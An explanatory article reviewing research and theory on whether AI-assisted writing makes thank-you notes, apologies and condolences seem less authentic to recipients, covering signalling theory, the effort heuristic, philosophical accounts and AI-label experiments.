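# Whether AI-assisted writing makes messages feel less authentic and personal to the people who receive them

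## What AI-mediated communication is and how studies measure authenticity

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which a computer system modifies, augments or generates messages on a sender's behalf. The term covers both autocorrect and a chatbot that writes a condolence letter from a one-line instruction. People have begun to use such tools for apologies, thank-you notes, dating messages and work email, and researchers have asked whether recipients find the results less authentic and less personal, and why. Recipients who react badly may dislike that a machine was involved at all, that the sender made less effort, or that the sender did not choose the words.

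The evidence is mixed, as Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026) found in *Human 2.0?*, a review of psychological research on AI. The results seem to depend largely on whether the recipient knows AI was used, what the occasion is, and whether participants judge an imagined message or take part in a live exchange.

### The definition and its dimensions

The standard definition of AI-mediated communication comes from Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), written before ChatGPT, when the obvious examples were grammar checkers and Gmail's ready-made replies. They define it as communication between people in which software acts on behalf of one of them to achieve some goal, such as seeming trustworthy or funny. This excludes talking to Siri or Alexa, since those assistants don't represent another person. Hancock and colleagues also left out algorithms that rank news feeds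 or filter email, because a concept that included every such tool would be too broad to guide research.

*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) still applies this definition, using it for feedback on students' work and messages to parents, where the teacher also speaks for a school. The definition is harder to apply to what *From Content to Strategy* (2026) calls AI-guided communication, in which a person asks a chatbot how to handle a difficult conversation and then writes the message alone. The advice may shape the whole message even though the chatbot wrote none of it.

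In all these cases the human remains the apparent source. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) makes this point using a typology by the communication researchers Sundar and Lee, which classes an AI that helps write personal messages as a "co-author". The recipient sees one name at the bottom and, unless told otherwise, credits that person with the whole message.

Hancock and colleagues listed five dimensions along which AI-mediated communication systems differ. Two of them, magnitude and autonomy, matter most for written personal messages. Magnitude is how much the system changes, from correcting a typo to writing an entirely new message. Autonomy is how far the system can act without the sender's supervision. The other three dimensions are the medium, the software's goal, and whether it serves the sender or the recipient.

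In *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*, Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues (2025) classified AI tools by magnitude and autonomy. Grammarly, which suggests small corrections to a user's writing, is low in both. Gmail's Smart Reply is high in magnitude because it supplies a whole message, but low in autonomy because it sends nothing until the user picks an option. Software that altered people's facial expressions in video calls without notifying them made small changes with high autonomy. The researchers found little work on tools that are high in both, and built a prototype of one. In it, one agent extracts facts from what one user says, and a second agent later rephrases them for another user and selects when to deliver them.

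### One thank-you note, five kinds of help

Suppose Daniel spent a week in hospital and his neighbour Ruth fed his cat, Biscuit. He owes her a thank-you note. The table lists five ways software could help him write it.

| Kind of help | Who chose the content | Who chose the words | Daniel's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Daniel | Daniel | Composes and types the whole note |
| Suggested reply | The system proposed it, Daniel accepted it | The system | Reads a few options and taps one |
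| Rewriting a draft | Daniel | Mostly the system | Writes a rough version, checks the new one |
| Drafting from a prompt | Daniel named the occasion, the system filled in the rest | The system | Types one line, reads the draft |
| Sending without review | The system, from a brief instruction | The system | Gives the instruction and never sees the note |

Almost nobody minds spelling correction. Hancock and colleagues thought it would be absurd to require messages to disclose autocorrection, and they cited earlier work in which readers still blamed writers, not the spellchecker, for spelling mistakes. But Google's Proofread tool also suggests changes to word choice, sentence structure and conciseness, according to *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail* (2026). If Daniel accepts every suggestion, he has moved from correction to rewriting, perhaps without noticing.

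Suggested replies answer a message the user has received. For example, Ruth writes that the cat, Biscuit, has eaten and that she hopes Daniel feels better. Gmail offers "Thank you so much, Ruth!" and Daniel taps it. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* (2026) introduced a newer version that draws on the conversation and imitates the user's style. It also announced free access to Help Me Write, which polishes emails or drafts them from scratch. Daniel could use it to rewrite four clumsy sentences of his own, in which case the thoughts remain his, or he could type "thank Ruth for feeding the cat, make it warm" and have it write the whole email.

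Drafting from a prompt has changed the most in the past year. Drafts used to be generic unless the sender supplied details. Google announced in *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) that the feature can now pull relevant details from a user's files and past emails and match the tone of earlier messages. Ruth might read a note that gives the right dates, mentions Biscuit's diet and sounds like Daniel, although he put none of this in his prompt.

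When an AI assistant sends a message without review, the user no longer makes the final decision about it. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page for its Claude assistant, says Claude can send and answer Gmail messages but asks for approval each time by default. On Team and Enterprise plans, the account's owners can let members skip that step, so a reply can go out "sight-unseen", as the technology site 9to5Google put it. Approval can also be limited to certain messages. One agent in the experiment in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) sent messages automatically but held back any that seemed to contain sensitive information until the user approved them.

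Two things change across the table: system control, which is the share of decisions about content and wording that the system makes instead of the sender, and the sender's effort. Often, the more the system decides, the less Daniel has to do. But a suggested reply takes him less work than a prompt, even though it comes earlier in the table. And if he rejects nine drafts and sends the tenth, he may spend forty minutes on a note he could have written by hand in five, even though the system worded every sentence. A message can also take little effort without any AI, as when Daniel types "Thanks for feeding the cat!" himself in a few seconds.

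Ruth sees none of this, so only perceived effort can influence her, meaning the time, thought and emotional work she believes Daniel put in. Forty minutes of prompting don't affect her unless she hears about them.

In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) had 727 participants each read a description of someone writing with AI and answer yes or no to whether the writer needed to disclose it. The descriptions separately varied how much effort the writer invested (high effort included long work on prompts), how deliberately the writer steered the AI towards a plan, how directly the AI's text went into the final version, and whether the writer could have managed without AI. Among participants who took the reader's perspective, deliberate steering cut the odds of calling disclosure necessary by about 70 per cent, while direct use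 of AI text multiplied them by about two and a half. Effort made no detectable difference.

That result only weakly favours control rather than effort, because the confidence interval for effort (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from nearly halving the odds to raising them by about 60 per cent. The texts included job applications, tutorials and blog posts. Wanting disclosure is also different from judging a message inauthentic.

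Control also matters in American copyright law. The U.S. Copyright Office explained in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that AI output is protected only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements, and that providing prompts alone does not qualify. This test determines who may own a text, so it doesn't answer Ruth's question of whether Daniel meant it.

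### Message, sender and relationship

Perceived authenticity is how far a recipient believes that a message expresses what the sender thinks and feels. Philosophers have usually treated authenticity as a property of the person rather than the text. *Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) finds a shared idea from Aristotle to Sartre that the motive for an authentic act comes from within the person acting. In the earlier versions of this idea, acting to manage other people's impressions is inauthentic. By that standard, a note that Daniel prompts an AI to write out of real gratitude might be authentic, while one he writes by hand only to look polite would not be. Because recipients like Ruth cannot know the sender's motives, researchers ask them what they believe.

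Questionnaires about the message use words such as authentic, sincere and personal, which overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. A note full of details from old emails can seem personal because it could only be for its recipient, yet express nothing the sender felt. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), a study of people writing replies to harmful posts, measured authentic tone and authentic thoughts separately. All three forms of AI help lowered the ratings for tone, but only co-writing without guidance lowered those for thoughts. The writers rated their own messages, so the result concerns how senders feel about their words. Still, it suggests that a single question about authenticity can fail to distinguish concerns about tone from concerns about thoughts.

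Other questions concern the sender. Warmth is a standard measure in social psychology of how kind, friendly and trustworthy someone seems, and researchers often pair it with competence. Vannoy and colleagues describe six experiments in which participants read love letters, bereavement cards and apologies, then rated the writers for warmth, morality, competence and trustworthiness. Whether a poor opinion of a note becomes a poor opinion of its sender depends on diagnosticity, which is how strongly the message counts as evidence about the sender's character. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) is about this link. If Ruth has known Daniel for ten years, one flat note is weak evidence about him, but the same note from a stranger on a dating site is stronger evidence because she knows little else about the sender.

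Relationship measures cover closeness, satisfaction and forgiveness. Research on apologies tends to mix these with judgments of the message, because people usually apologise to be forgiven. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that recipients may find AI-generated apologies hollow and want more personal cues before they forgive. But recipients can judge a message hollow and still forgive the sender, which is a change in the relationship, as people sometimes do when someone they love apologises badly. For the same reason, an experiment in which strangers rate one note for sincerity provides no direct evidence about friendships.

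### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants imagine a situation and rate a message or its sender. For example, participants might imagine that they fed a neighbour's cat, read a note he sent them that he wrote with an AI tool, and rate how sincere it is. Fang and colleagues chose the method because it let them combine many factors that they could not control in people's actual writing. However, participants have not lived through the situation and have no history with the sender, and the description directs their attention to the AI in a way that ordinary life may not.

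Random assignment means that chance decides which version each participant sees. If some participants read Daniel's note with an AI label (a statement that AI wrote it or helped to write it) and others read it without one, random assignment spreads people who dislike AI about evenly between the groups. A difference in the average ratings then suggests that the label affected them, although a small difference could be due to chance.

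Preregistration is a public, dated plan that researchers file before they collect data. For example, they might commit to comparing sincerity ratings from 400 people. If they find a difference in warmth but not in sincerity, they cannot claim that they set out to test warmth. This safeguard is useful because the field has so many possible outcome measures.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a rating from its group's average. If unlabelled notes average 5.5 on a seven-point sincerity scale, labelled notes average 4.7, and the standard deviation is 1.6, the disclosure penalty (the drop in ratings when AI use is made known) is 0.8 points and d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal.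 If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 31 per cent of those for unlabelled notes fall below the average for labelled notes.

Eta squared is the share of the total variation in ratings associated with a factor. An eta squared of 0.06 for the label would mean that it accounts for 6 per cent of that variation, with the rest due to everything else, such as participants' temperaments and tastes in prose. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an eta squared of about 0.06, so the same result can seem sizeable as d and negligible as eta squared. Many papers report partial eta squared, which leaves out variation due to the other factors in the experiment and is therefore often larger.

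Mediation analysis tests whether data fit a proposed chain of causes, for example that a label lowers perceived effort, which in turn lowers perceived authenticity. The analyst estimates each link and multiplies the estimates to get the indirect effect. In *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, disclosures that seemed authentic reduced suspicions of "AI washing" (overstated claims about AI) by 1.32 points, and each one-point drop in suspicion was associated with a 0.67-point rise in perceived competence. The indirect effect on perceived competence was therefore about 0.88 points. The full chain, from the disclosure to the intention to pledge money, had an indirect effect of 0.761, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.335 to 1.351. Because the interval excludes zero, the analysis supports the chain.

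This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the experiment itself, because participants were randomly assigned a disclosure to read but not a level of suspicion. Something else could have driven both their suspicion and their view of the creator's competence. The same problem arises when researchers measure perceived effort after showing a label and report that effort "explains" the loss of authenticity. Participants may have judged the note insincere first and then concluded that Daniel did not try very hard. To test whether effort is a cause, an experimenter has to vary it directly, for instance by telling half of the participants that Daniel spent an hour on his prompts.

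## Theories of why effort and control should matter to recipients

### Costly signals

Ruth can't observe whether Daniel is grateful, so she has to infer it from what he does. Economists and biologists have studied this kind of inference for decades. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of hiring, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. A degree is evidence of ability if able people find it easier to earn, because less able people will then decide it isn't worth the trouble. This holds even if the course taught nothing useful for the job. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi offered a similar explanation for the peacock's tail. A weak male could not survive with such a burden, so a peahen can take the tail as a sign of health.

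By the same reasoning, a thank-you note is evidence of care when it is harder for an uncaring sender to write than for a caring one. If Daniel is grateful, he has already thought about what Ruth did for him, so the sentences come fairly easily. Had he barely noticed the favour, he would have to invent the feeling as well as the words, and would probably settle for "Thanks!".

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) applies signalling theory to writing. Drawing on earlier research, it lists three qualities that make a signal seem costly: it is hard to fake, other people can verify it, and it requires a sacrifice from the sender. A handwritten apology has more of each quality than a text message. Zhu and Molnar argue that generative AI weakens all three, because anyone can produce a convincing message, readers can't reliably tell how much of it a machine wrote, and the sender gives up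 very little time.

Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that Zahavi and the many biologists who agreed with him were wrong to think costlier signals are more honest. Later models showed that the cost an honest signaller pays is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep signals honest. Signals stay honest when dishonest signallers face higher costs for the same signal or gain less from it. The same reasoning applies to personal messages. Suppose Daniel writes to thank Ruth for feeding his pet. If the note would take an evening whether or not he was grateful, the time he spent is evidence of gratitude only if being grateful gave him more reason to spend it. A note that takes ten seconds can also be strong evidence. "You fed him every day, even with your allergy" is easy to write for someone who noticed Ruth sneezing and hard for someone who didn't.

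### An apology in numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new information, shows how much a message can prove. Suppose Daniel promised to water Ruth's tomatoes while she was away but forgot, and the plants died. He then sends her a careful apology. The numbers here are invented. Before the apology arrives, Ruth thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is truly sorry. She also believes that 80 per cent of sorry people would write a careful apology, but only 10 per cent of people who weren't sorry would bother.

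P(sorry, given the apology) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.89

In a hypothetical group of 100 forgetful neighbours, 50 are sorry and 50 are not. Forty of the sorry ones and five of the others write an apology, so 40 of the 45 apologies (89 per cent) are sincere.

Suppose AI now makes a careful apology easy for everyone, so that 90 per cent of people who are sorry send one, and so do 80 per cent of people who aren't. The probability that someone who sends a careful apology is sorry is then 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or about 53 per cent. The words Ruth reads may be the same as before, but her estimate rises only three points, from 50 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two groups' rates of apologising, which has fallen from 8 to about 1.1.

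Daniel's neighbour still learns something if he sends no apology. Of the hundred neighbours, 15 now send nothing, and only five of those are sorry, so her estimate of the chance that he is sorry falls from 50 to 33 per cent. A careful apology becomes rather like saying "please", in that including it does little to improve her view of Daniel, but she thinks worse of him if he leaves it out.

This calculation assumes that Ruth can't tell which apologies involved AI. If she can, the result depends on who uses it. Suppose that of the 50 neighbours who are sorry, 30 write their own apology, ten use AI and ten send nothing. Of the 50 who aren't sorry, five write their own, 35 use AI and ten send nothing. Then ten of the 45 AI-written apologies, or 22 per cent, come from someone who is sorry. Daniel would have done better to send nothing, because half of the neighbours who stay silent are sorry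 and Ruth's estimate would have stayed at 50 per cent.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* distinguishes between two ways an AI label might affect a kind message. The label might make the message weaker evidence of warmth, or it might itself be evidence that the sender is cold. The paper argues for the first explanation and tests it with a signal-validity score, which compares how likely warm and cold people are to send a given message. Its reasoning relies more on ease than on effort. It proposes that people expect warm individuals to express warmth directly and without much difficulty, so needing help makes the warmth look weaker.

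### Mental proof

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, treat costly signals as one kind of "mental proof", an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about someone's mind, such as what they value, intend or know. People rely on these proofs where trust is low and nobody can easily enforce honesty, as in hiring and dating.

Besides costly signalling, Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe proof of knowledge, in which a person shows they know something by doing what only someone with that knowledge could do. The line about Ruth's allergy is an example, because it shows that Daniel paid attention even if he spent little time typing. But it is weaker proof if his email assistant could have found the allergy in an old message, as Gmail's newer drafting tool might. AI can therefore weaken a detailed, personal note as well as a generic one.

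They also consider whether AI might only halve the effort an apology takes for both sincere and insincere people, or make that effort equal for them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful apology takes a remorseful person 2 units of effort and an indifferent person 6, and either would put in up to 4 units to be forgiven. Only the remorseful person writes. If AI halves the effort to 1 and 3 units, both write, and the apology no longer distinguishes them. The remorseful person can fix this by doing twice as much, for example by writing a longer and more searching apology, which brings the effort back to 2 and 6. If AI instead reduces the effort to 1 unit for both, writing more won't help. The remorseful person has to do something that AI doesn't make easier, such as turning up at Ruth's door with new tomato plants.

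The theory explains less where trust is already high. A woman who has been happily married for thirty years doesn't need a birthday card to prove her husband's love, but she may still mind a great deal if ChatGPT wrote it, presumably because she wanted something from the card other than evidence of his love.

### The effort heuristic

The effort heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge the value of a piece of work by the labour they think it took. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) told some participants that a poet had spent 4 hours on a poem and told others 18 hours. The 18-hour group rated the same poem more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In another experiment, participants compared two paintings and tended to prefer the one they believed had taken 26 hours instead of 4. People who called themselves art experts relied on effort as much as novices did.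 In a third experiment, participants judged pictures of medieval armour, and the supposed hours of work influenced them more when the picture was blurry and the armour was harder to assess.

Under the heuristic, Ruth likes the note better because she hears that it took an hour. She doesn't have to consider what an uncaring Daniel would have done, as she would under signalling theory. The heuristic should have the most influence when there is no objective standard of quality, as with thank-you notes.

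The evidence for the effort heuristic, the tendency to take effort as a sign of quality, is less solid than its fame suggests. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the original study's first two experiments and confirmed the result for paintings but not the one for the poem. A revised second attempt at the poem experiment gave mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that the inference depends on which belief about art people have in mind. Participants took effort as a sign of quality when the experiment brought to mind the idea that good art takes effort, but not when it brought to mind the idea that it takes talent.

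People may hold both kinds of belief about personal messages, with some thinking that a good apology takes work and others that sincere words come without effort. Hearing that Daniel laboured over his apology might not help him with the second group. These experiments also concern the quality of an object, and a recipient could think a letter beautifully written and still doubt that the sender meant it.

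### Other reasons to mind

Another explanation for why AI-assisted messages may feel less authentic, apart from the sender's lack of effort, is that the words are not the sender's own. The philosopher Battisti (2025) develops this view in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* through an invented couple, Jamie and Kia. Jamie settles an argument by pasting Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviewing its replies and sending them. Battisti thinks Jamie has wronged Kia, even though the replies match what Jamie intends.

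Battisti explains this by distinguishing two kinds of obligation between partners. A man who promised to get the lawn mowed can keep his promise by hiring a gardener. But if he hires a psychologist to console his partner after her sister's death, he has failed her, even if the psychologist is better at it, because she wanted comfort from him. Battisti puts apologies in this second category. For a partner to see an act as authentic, the person must do the thinking and feeling that produce it, and the act must fit the character they have shown in the relationship. Training ChatGPT on all of Jamie's old messages might make its output fit Jamie's character, but Jamie would still not have worked out what to say.

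In this account, system control matters more than the time saved. Battisti points out that some people apologise well with little effort, and nobody blames them for it. He accepts grammar checks, translation, and even long conversations in which a chatbot helps someone understand their own feelings. He thinks a friend who dictates the apology raises the same problem as a chatbot, though friends are less available than ChatGPT and more likely to refuse.

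Philosophers worried about automating personal messages before chatbots could write them well. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, discusses Evan Selinger's objections to BroApp, which sent automatic messages to a man's partner so that he could spend more time with his friends. One objection concerned agency and responsibility.

Another possibility is that recipients mind the deception. Wang and Luppi (2026), who studied public discussion of AI in romantic life, use the term "covert triad" for a relationship that seems to have two parties but has a third, the AI, which only one partner knows about. If recipients object only to the deception, disclosing the AI use should solve the problem. Battisti doubts that it would, because Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie told her about ChatGPT from the start. Students hide cheat sheets in exams because using them is already wrong,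 and having AI write an apology could also be wrong whether or not the sender hides it.

People may also simply dislike machines in emotional matters. *Botsourcing and Outsourcing* (Norton, 2014) found that people consider robots better suited to jobs that require thinking than to jobs that require feeling. A University of Kent summary of six British studies seems to fit, since using AI harmed people's impressions of the user more for tasks such as love letters and apologies than for tasks such as computer code. But every other theory in this section would predict the same result, because people don't expect code to express feelings.

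The last account concerns what the sender misses by not writing. Ten-Herng Lai and Alfred Archer argue in a 2026 philosophy paper that people learn what they value partly by putting their feelings into words (summarised in StudyFinds' *AI Flirting Tools On Dating Apps Can Weaken Emotional Skills*, 2026). In one of their examples, Eileen thinks of herself as unambitious, but a promotion makes her proud. If she stops to make sense of that pride, she may learn that recognition at work matters to her more than she knew. Someone who habitually uses AI to express such feelings could end up understanding themselves less well.

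Lai and Archer describe three simplified types of user. Complete Outsourcers send what the AI wrote without asking whether it is true to their feelings. For example, a break-up text might thank a partner for their time together when the sender mostly regrets it. First Drafters give the AI a rough idea and edit the result, which lets them remove feelings they don't have. But they skip the harder step of putting a raw feeling into words, and a polished draft may persuade them that they feel whatever it says. Reflective Engagers use AI to help them ask themselves better questions, and Lai and Archer worry least about them.

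The argument rests on philosophy and on evidence from other studies. In one cited experiment, people who wrote opinion pieces with a deliberately biased AI were more likely to echo its slant, and most didn't notice. Whether the same happens with grief or remorse is an open question. According to StudyFinds, the argument mainly concerns people who use AI for emotional tasks several times a day, and the loss it describes is the sender's.

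Still, a recipient could have good reason to care who wrote a message. If Daniel had to write his own apology, he might realise that he often makes promises to Ruth and forgets them. If ChatGPT writes it, he may not notice this, and may let the next tomatoes die too. Wang and Luppi call the work of putting felt experience into words "articulation labor", and treat it as the expressive part of emotional labour. The Prindle Institute (2023), an American ethics centre, argues that working out how to express care is already an act of care, so some of the thought that is supposed to count is missing when ChatGPT does it.

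### Whether choosing and checking can show care

These accounts may undervalue what the sender still does. People buy greeting cards with verses by strangers, and some recipients keep them for years. The buyer chose the card, signed it and remembered the date. Someone who reads an AI draft closely, deletes a sentence that isn't true and decides to send the rest has also made choices with the recipient in mind.

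Battisti takes a version of this objection seriously. If Jamie usually avoids arguments and feels unable to express himself well, asking ChatGPT for help could show more commitment to Kia than another week of silence. Couples without a shared first language may reconcile more easily with an AI tool. The Prindle Institute asks whether letting a machine write the first draft of a condolence letter could be a mercy for someone who might otherwise have to relive an old trauma.

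Battisti replies that reviewing a message is not enough if the sender never thought about what it should contain. That seems too strict for a two-line birthday greeting, but more plausible for an apology, where the recipient wants to know that the sender understands what they did. Under signalling theory, by contrast, careful checking is good evidence of care if uncaring senders wouldn't do it. But Ruth can't tell from the finished note whether Daniel checked it or sent the first draft unread. A greeting card avoids this problem because the recipient knows that someone had to go out and buy it.

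### What each account predicts

Four tests can help separate the accounts. In the table, a "drop" means the recipient thinks less of the message or its sender than if the sender had written it alone. The second test assumes the recipient knows about the hour of prompting.

| Account | Another person helps | Sender spends an hour on prompts | Sender discloses AI use | AI helps with an unkind message |
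|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly signalling | Drop, if the help made the message easy | Smaller drop, if an uncaring sender wouldn't bother | Drop remains | Sender seems less cold |
| Effort heuristic | Depends on total labour, perhaps including the helper's | Little or no drop | Drop remains if the message seems quick | Message seems a poorer piece of work; no clear prediction about the sender |
| Lost control | Drop, if the helper chose the words | Smaller drop, but only if the prompts settle what the message says | Drop remains | Sender gets less of the blame |
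| Deception | Drop, if the sender hides the help | Drop remains if the sender hid the AI | No drop | Sender seems worse if the AI use was secret |
| Dislike of machines | No drop | Drop remains | Drop remains | Sender seems no better, perhaps worse |
| Skipped self-examination | Drop if the helper writes, none if the helper only asks questions | Smaller drop, if prompting makes the sender reflect | Drop remains | Unclear; sender may seem careless more than cold |

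The best way to test whether people object to AI itself is to compare it with help from another person. If a recipient minds just as much when the sender's sister writes his apology, the problem can't be AI alone. Boasts and accusations offer another test. A general dislike of AI should make any message look worse, whereas *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* predicts that an AI label will soften the impression these messages leave.

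Heavy prompting is harder to interpret. Daniel could spend an hour typing "make it warmer" or an hour explaining what he did and why he regrets it. Both take effort, but only the second gives him much control over the content, and it probably involves more reflection. If participants in an experiment are told only that he "worked on the prompts for an hour", they have to guess which he did. Ruth might even think less of him for spending the hour if she believes that a sorry person wouldn't have needed it.

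Disclosure is similarly ambiguous. When Daniel tells Ruth that he used ChatGPT, he is being honest with her. If his email program labels the note instead, it may look more like he was caught, and a recipient who resents deception could react quite differently.

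## Experiments that put an AI label on an identical message

In a label experiment, everyone reads the same message, and only its stated origin differs between groups. If the groups' average ratings clearly differ, the cause must be people's beliefs about who or what wrote the message, not the quality of the writing.

Researchers can run this test with any text, because the label doesn't have to be true. Some have written messages themselves and told participants that a machine wrote them. Others have had a chatbot write every message and let half the participants think a person did. Because these experiments keep the wording the same, they can't detect how AI changes the writing itself, such as whether ChatGPT would have made Daniel's note funnier or blander.

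### Condolences before ChatGPT

*Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?* (Liu, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment, from before ChatGPT's release, in which 147 participants read 12 emails written by the researchers. The emails were product inquiries, party invitations and messages consoling a friend whose pet had died. A sentence above each email attributed it to the sender, to the sender using a smart auto-complete system, or to an advanced AI system writing on the sender's behalf. Each participant saw the same attribution for all 12 emails.

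The researchers measured trust by averaging three ratings on a five-point scale. For the condolences, participants rated whether the sender understood the loss, was concerned for the friend and believed what the email said, which comes close to measuring perceived authenticity. Trust in the condolences averaged 4.59 when participants thought the sender wrote them and 4.18 when they thought an AI did, with auto-complete in between. Labelling the condolences as fully AI-written therefore lowered trust by about 0.4 points, but it remained well above the middle of the scale.

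The fall was smaller for invitations (0.22) and product inquiries (0.28), but the difference between types of email could be due to chance. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the overall averages in Liu and colleagues' text don't match their averages for each type.

They were also somewhat surprised that people trusted the condolences more than the product inquiries, even when they thought AI wrote both. This is weak evidence about whether people accept AI condolences, because the questions differed between the two types of email. For product inquiries, one question was whether the customer was likely to buy the product.

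Ten students took the survey and then gave interviews. All ten thought it was inappropriate to let an autonomous AI tool write highly personal emails, but they had mostly explained their ratings by the emails' tone and detail. One said they "totally forgot" about the AI while reading. A label can only affect readers who keep it in mind, which is also a problem in later studies.

### John's apology

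Liu and colleagues showed that an AI label can lower trust in a kind message, but they did not show why. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University labelled both kind and unkind messages to test their idea that a label only weakens a message as evidence.

Participants imagined that they and a friend, John, belonged to a group that plans neighbourhood events. In one version, the participant organised a fair with John's help. People at a meeting harshly criticised the parts John had worked on, and he sent an apology that included the sentence "I honestly thought they'd help, but I guess I messed up." In the other version, John was the organiser, the participant was the helper, and John sent a message blaming the participant. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote both messages. Half the participants saw the added line "parts of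 this message were written with the help of AI", and the rest saw no label.

The first study measured how well a message distinguishes warm people from cold ones. Participants rated how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be, each on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the two answers into a signal-validity score:

Signal validity for warmth = P(warm person would send it) ÷ [P(warm person would send it) + P(cold person would send it)]

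If a participant gives John's apology an 8 for a warm person and a 2 for a cold one, its score is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80, which makes it fairly strong evidence of warmth. If another participant sees the label and answers 6 and 6, the score is 0.50, and for that participant the apology is not evidence of either warmth or coldness. A score below 0.50 means the apology is evidence of coldness.

This calculation is Bayes' rule for someone who starts out thinking that John is equally likely to be warm or cold, with ratings as a rough substitute for probabilities. Because the scale runs from 1 to 9, no message can score above 0.90 or below 0.10, however revealing it is.

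The study had 119 participants, about 30 for each version. The apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, a large difference (d is about 1.1). It was also statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that size. Participants who saw the label treated the apology as no evidence of warmth. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but this change was not significant. It may still be real, since d is about 0.6 and an effect of that size is easy to miss with groups this small.

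The second study was preregistered and had 280 participants. It added a thank-you message and a brag in which John took credit for a fair that people had praised. This time participants rated the warmth of John himself on a seven-point scale, using traits such as kind, trustworthy and unfriendly, with the negative traits reverse-scored.

| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label | Change |
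|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23, not significant |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14, not significant |

The drops are large for both thanks (d of about 0.9) and apologies (about 1.3). Zhu and Molnar, who tested more than 1,300 American participants, also found a disclosure penalty for messages such as an emailed apology, according to a University of Michigan article.

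### Weaker evidence or a mark against the sender

The table fits the idea that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender. Ratings of John's warmth varied by 1.75 points depending on what he sent when messages had no label, but by only 0.54 when they did, as if participants were relying less on the message and more on what they already assumed about a friend. If they had thought using AI was itself cold, the label should also have lowered his ratings when he bragged or laid blame.

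The groups were small, with about 35 people for each version of each message, which limits how strongly the results support this. For brags, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.8. That rules out a fall as large as the one for thanks, so the label probably doesn't reduce warmth by the same amount for every message. But the results don't show that the label made John look any better. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise as small as the one for brags (d ≈ 0.2), the researchers would have needed nearly 400 people in each group.

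The paper's abstract says that AI help makes people seem less cold when they blame someone, but neither study found a significant change for blame. The claim remains a plausible prediction, so someone who sends an angry message can't count on an AI label to soften it.

The label also lowered ratings of John's competence across all four messages, from 4.70 to 4.09, which weaker evidence doesn't obviously explain. The researchers found no clear sign that the drop depended on which message he sent. Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that John was less capable. Some may also have marked him down for effort, since the competence scale included the trait "hard working".

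The researchers asked everyone who saw a label why they thought John had used AI. They sorted the 139 answers into five kinds of reason, and some answers gave more than one.

| Reason for John's AI use | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| He needed help finding the words | 73 |
| The subject was sensitive | 30 |
| He wanted to save time | 22 |
| He was lazy | 11 |
| He had little regard for the other person | 9 |

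The researchers classed laziness as a matter of competence and concluded that people rarely questioned John's warmth. Laziness could equally mean that he didn't care enough to write, but even counted that way, unflattering judgments of his character would total only 20 of 145.

Participants mentioned difficulty with words more than twice as often as they mentioned saved time and laziness combined. This fits the paper's emphasis on ease better than the idea that recipients mainly resent senders for saving effort. However, the counts combine kind and unkind messages, and participants may not know what influenced the ratings they had just given. The experiment also didn't vary how hard John worked, so it can't separate the effect of effort from the effect of control.

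### What readers assume without a label

The size of a penalty depends partly on what the comparison group believes. Participants who saw John's unlabelled messages were not told that he wrote them alone, and a few may have suspected AI.

In the main experiment of *The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025), 120 participants read a note that a woman named Roberta sent with flowers to her friend Anna in the hospital, who either had just given birth or was terminally ill. Participants rated the note's authenticity, learned where Roberta had got the words, and rated it again. The first ratings averaged about 3.8 out of 5. The average fell to 2.08 among those who learned that Roberta had used ChatGPT, but rose to 4.35 among those who learned that she had written the note herself.

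An experiment that compares "written by AI" with "written by the sender" may therefore find a bigger gap than one that compares an AI label with no label. Having people rate the same note before and after learning one new fact probably also enlarges the changes in their ratings, because they can easily guess what effect the researchers expect.

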